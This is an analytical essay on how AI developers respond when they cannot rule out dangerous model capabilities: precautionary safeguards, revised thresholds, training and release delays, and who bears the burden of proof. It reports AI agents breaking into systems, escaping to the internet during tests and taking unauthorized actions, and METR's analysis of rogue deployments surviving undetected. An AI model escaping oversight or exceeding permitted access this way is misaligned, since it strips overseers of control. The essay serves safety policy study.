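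The estimate of how much AI helps researchers depends heavily on which measure of the pace is right. If the true factor is 1.4, the figure METR found when it included every developer's models, methods need to arrive only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. AI would then multiply researchers' labour by about 2.6 to 3.2, instead of 4 to 9, before any allowance for easy ideas running out. The staff polls fit the higher range better, but they are too imprecise to show which range is right.

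## What developers do when they can no longer rule the danger out

When developers can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they rarely abandon the model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead taken precautions, relied on safeguards, changed their definitions of danger and delayed their work.

### Treating the model as dangerous anyway

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, that its policy prescribed for models with that ability. Anthropic says these safeguards include automatic filters on requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights.

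Such a precaution can make sense even if the model is probably harmless. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm to expect from a dangerous model without safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and K their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × e × H > K

Suppose precautions such as filtering a model's answers cost $100 million a year and would prevent half of the $100 billion in yearly harm expected if the model is dangerous. They are worth their cost if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 500. Halting work on the model costs a company far more, so the chance of danger must be higher to justify a halt. This may be why companies have accepted precautions much more readily than pauses.

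Anthropic's precaution depended on safeguards that had gaps. Because of a lapse, its contractors' conversations went unfiltered for most of the first year in which it relied on the filters. In mid-May 2025, just before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision, but it mattered more than that suggests because Opus 4 was the first model to need the standard.

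### Accepting the rating and relying on safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main danger levels, "High" and "Critical". In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's first "Critical" rating, for hacking, began the same way. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model. It based this on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. By 3 September it no longer had any doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, explains that the model does not need step-by-step human direction. Given suitable tools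 and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks that use them. The model's later success against the UK's hardest simulated network supports the rating.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. For Astra, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI also planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

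OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, was worded more strictly. It allowed further development only of models that rated "high" or below with safeguards in place. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, called this commitment "effectively toothless" because OpenAI could continue with work that made a model safer, or with any work it could reasonably assure itself was safe. Under both versions, a company satisfied with its own safeguards could continue development.

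A developer that accepts the rating no longer has to prove that its model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI can concede that Astra is able to attack well-protected systems and argue about whether its safeguards will prevent such attacks. But OpenAI first announced its suspicion 27 days before it released the model, when much of the development was presumably over. A rule about safeguards during development comes too late if the developer has to test a nearly finished model to learn that the rule applies. The test itself can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. To protect a whole training run, a company would have to apply the "Critical" safeguards from the start, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

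### Rewriting the threshold

A capability threshold is a company's own definition, so the company can change it. Anthropic has revised two of its most important ones several times:

| Policy in force from | Automated AI research | More advanced biological weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme |
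| February 2026 | Fully automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams; in practice, two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Significantly helping attackers, such as an expert-backed team, make a weapon with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19 |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | – |
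| May 2026 | – | Revised again; Anthropic judged Mythos 5 by whether it could replace scarce, world-leading experts |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress, plausibly through automation | – |

A critic can fairly say that Anthropic changes its thresholds when a model gets close to them, much as NASA redefined failure when the shuttle's turbine blades began to crack. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the entry-level research threshold for its models was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, a new policy dropped that threshold. In biology, the company warned in February that its margin for ruling out the danger was narrowing. It revised the definition of that threshold in May and soon afterwards placed Mythos 5 below the new one.

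Anthropic's reasons are better than NASA's were. A model that can do a junior researcher's job is not a danger to the world for that reason alone, while doubling the pace of AI progress is much closer to the harm the company fears. The March 2025 policy already included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the main change in February was to remove the lower of the two levels. The February wording on biology was broader in covering expert-backed teams as well as state programmes, but narrower in requiring a worse weapon. Anthropic said it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

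Developers have also revised some rules because they could not measure what the rules required. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict one with its methods. It changed the policy to acknowledge this, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work.

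Two other facts count in Anthropic's favour. It wrote its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 even though the old policy did not require it to. And in November 2026, about eight and a half months after the February revision, it announced that it had met the new research threshold rather than revise the threshold again to avoid admitting this.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether a company revised a threshold because it understood the danger better or because a model was about to cross it. A company could remove most of the suspicion by judging each model under the definition in force when training began and also publishing the verdict under the new definition. This would take little extra work, since both verdicts rely on largely the same evidence.

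### Slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed their work. OpenAI did so in August 2026, after its agents' break-ins and its discovery about Astra. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only when their teams met set security criteria.

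On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger set of delays. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

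The pause on releases shows the limits of the precaution Anthropic took in 2025, when it released Opus 4 because it trusted its filters to make up for its doubts about the model. By late 2026 it doubted the filters as well. A pause on release protects the public from misuse, but only the limits on employees' use address the dangers of using a model inside the company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures buy. Its results appear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026):

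| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research on more capable AI | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks until automation of nearly all office work |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for all frontier developers | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

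Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the forecast assumes the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The longer wait is only a proposal. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

Delaying a training run for six weeks slows progress by much less than six weeks because research continues in the meantime. If training methods improve sixfold a year, they improve by a factor of 6^(6/52), or about 1.23, in six weeks. The delayed run should therefore get about 23 per cent more out of the same computing power, which makes up for part of the lost time. By contrast, waiting before using each new model for research slows the research itself, and the effect adds up from one model to the next.

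A delay can be useful even if it hardly changes the date when dangerous abilities arrive, because the company may be better prepared for them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Six weeks of their work may matter more than the two or three days by which the date changes. That depends on what they achieve, which Anthropic will judge itself. The company has said it could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

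Outsiders cannot easily check how much a company gives up by delaying. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on the later stages of their training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose such a trick. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a broader complaint about the summer's slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

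Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Anthropic's return-to-work criteria for its engineers were closer to this approach than its six-week minimum was. But such a standard helps outsiders only if the company publishes it before the pause ends.

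### Able to start, but not to keep going

A developer can also retreat to a weaker claim, conceding that a model could start to cause harm but arguing that it could not keep going long enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, reached a similar conclusion about AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

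METR examined the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents had the means to start one, any motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down.

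Anthropic had included a similar fallback in its February 2026 policy. When sabotage by an AI first becomes plausible, the company expects the safety argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk gets harder to rule out, part of the argument becomes that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually have to go unnoticed.

The weaker claim combines inability with control, because it depends on the defenders as well as the model. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering a rogue deployment. The deployment's chance of surviving for 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If careless monitoring lowers the daily chance of discovery to 2 per cent, the same model's deployment has a 55 per cent chance of surviving that long. A developer that relies on this claim therefore has to show that somebody is watching and will act.

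OpenAI had started the test runs itself that summer, so its agents were not a rogue deployment. But nearly eight weeks passed between the agents' first escape to the internet and the end of the tests. Even agents that are bad at hiding can keep going for a long time if nobody investigates the signs.

The claim also does not cover every kind of catastrophe. It applies to the risk that AI agents will gradually take control of a company's computers, which takes time. But a model could give someone the missing step in making a pathogen in one conversation, without having to sustain anything afterward.

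METR expected the weaker claim to stop being true soon, too. It wrote that rogue deployments would probably become substantially more robust "in the coming months", and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its agreement with the companies also limited what readers could learn. Companies could redact private information and withdraw silently before approving its use, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and dropped out. METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. But the companies could not veto the report, unlike some of METR's earlier work.

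### Who has to prove what

When evidence about a model is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether work should stop until the developer shows that the model is safe, or continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. Collman and colleagues favour the first approach, which the nuclear industry follows. They published their paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), but speak only for themselves. They point out that nobody may legally run a nuclear plant without a deep understanding of how it works and enough backup systems to survive several unprecedented failures. No AI company understands its models that well, and an AI accident could be far worse than a meltdown.

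Collman and colleagues examined company policies from early 2025 and OpenAI's 2023 policy, and found that none of them put a number on the risk. They want each company to publish how much risk it is willing to accept and an estimate of the total risk it creates, including risks nobody has thought of. They also want it to estimate how often its tests miss a danger. If the estimated risk is unacceptable, they say the company should "actually stop, or state explicitly why you think it is worth continuing on net."

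The argument about missed dangers is especially strong because OpenAI could investigate and overrule an alarming test result but had no comparable procedure for a falsely reassuring one. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey was one-sided in the same way.

The demand for numbers is easier to dispute. Goemans and colleagues left an overall risk figure out of their safety case to avoid false precision. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if the company states it openly and updates it, since others can then challenge it. Giving a range, with the reasons for it, would partly satisfy both. Someone who thought the true risk was 10 per cent could then at least find the step in the reasoning that led the company to 0.1 per cent.

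Anthropic's main objection to stopping is that its competitors would continue. Under its earlier policy, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose the chance to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

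Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders took the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, so it broke no rule. But a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic gave this one up before ever having to keep it. In April the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

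A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument about competitors with numbers. If there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well when Anthropic builds advanced AI first, but only a 60 per cent chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, even though a 20 per cent risk of disaster is enormous. This reasoning sets no upper limit on risk. It would equally favour continuing if the chances were 10 and 5 per cent, as long as the company believed it was safer than its rivals, and every company probably believes that.

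It also assumes that staying in the race doesn't make rivals more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and its presence hurries the others enough to lower their chance of a good outcome from 60 to 50 per cent. The chance that things go well if it continues is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%

compared with 60 per cent if it stops. With a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, continuing would give 65 per cent. The case for staying in the race therefore depends on how likely the careful company is to win and how much it speeds up everyone else. Nobody has good figures for either.

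Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei thinks Anthropic makes up for this by setting an example, because other companies copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this effect but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If that is right, copying them will not make the other companies safe.

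Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A nuclear operator must convince a regulator that its plant is safe before starting, whereas Anthropic will continue until it has convinced itself that safety is impossible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop, and that a 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

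The two sides are closer on what rule should apply to everyone. Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, any developer above a threshold be required to make a strong argument that its systems are safe, and that outside bodies ideally decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic will not commit to this unconditionally and alone, but it has made some promises that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Amodei also wants the US government to be able to block both the training and the release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. This is much like nuclear licensing, but it puts more of the burden on the regulator.

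A shared rule needs a way to check that nobody is cheating. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's June warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that anyone who secretly kept training could take the lead. The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

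Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for those tools, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume work as slowly as possible without losing to China. Under this plan, doubt is enough to justify the initial pause, and competition justifies resuming only after a real attempt to get the rival to stop too.
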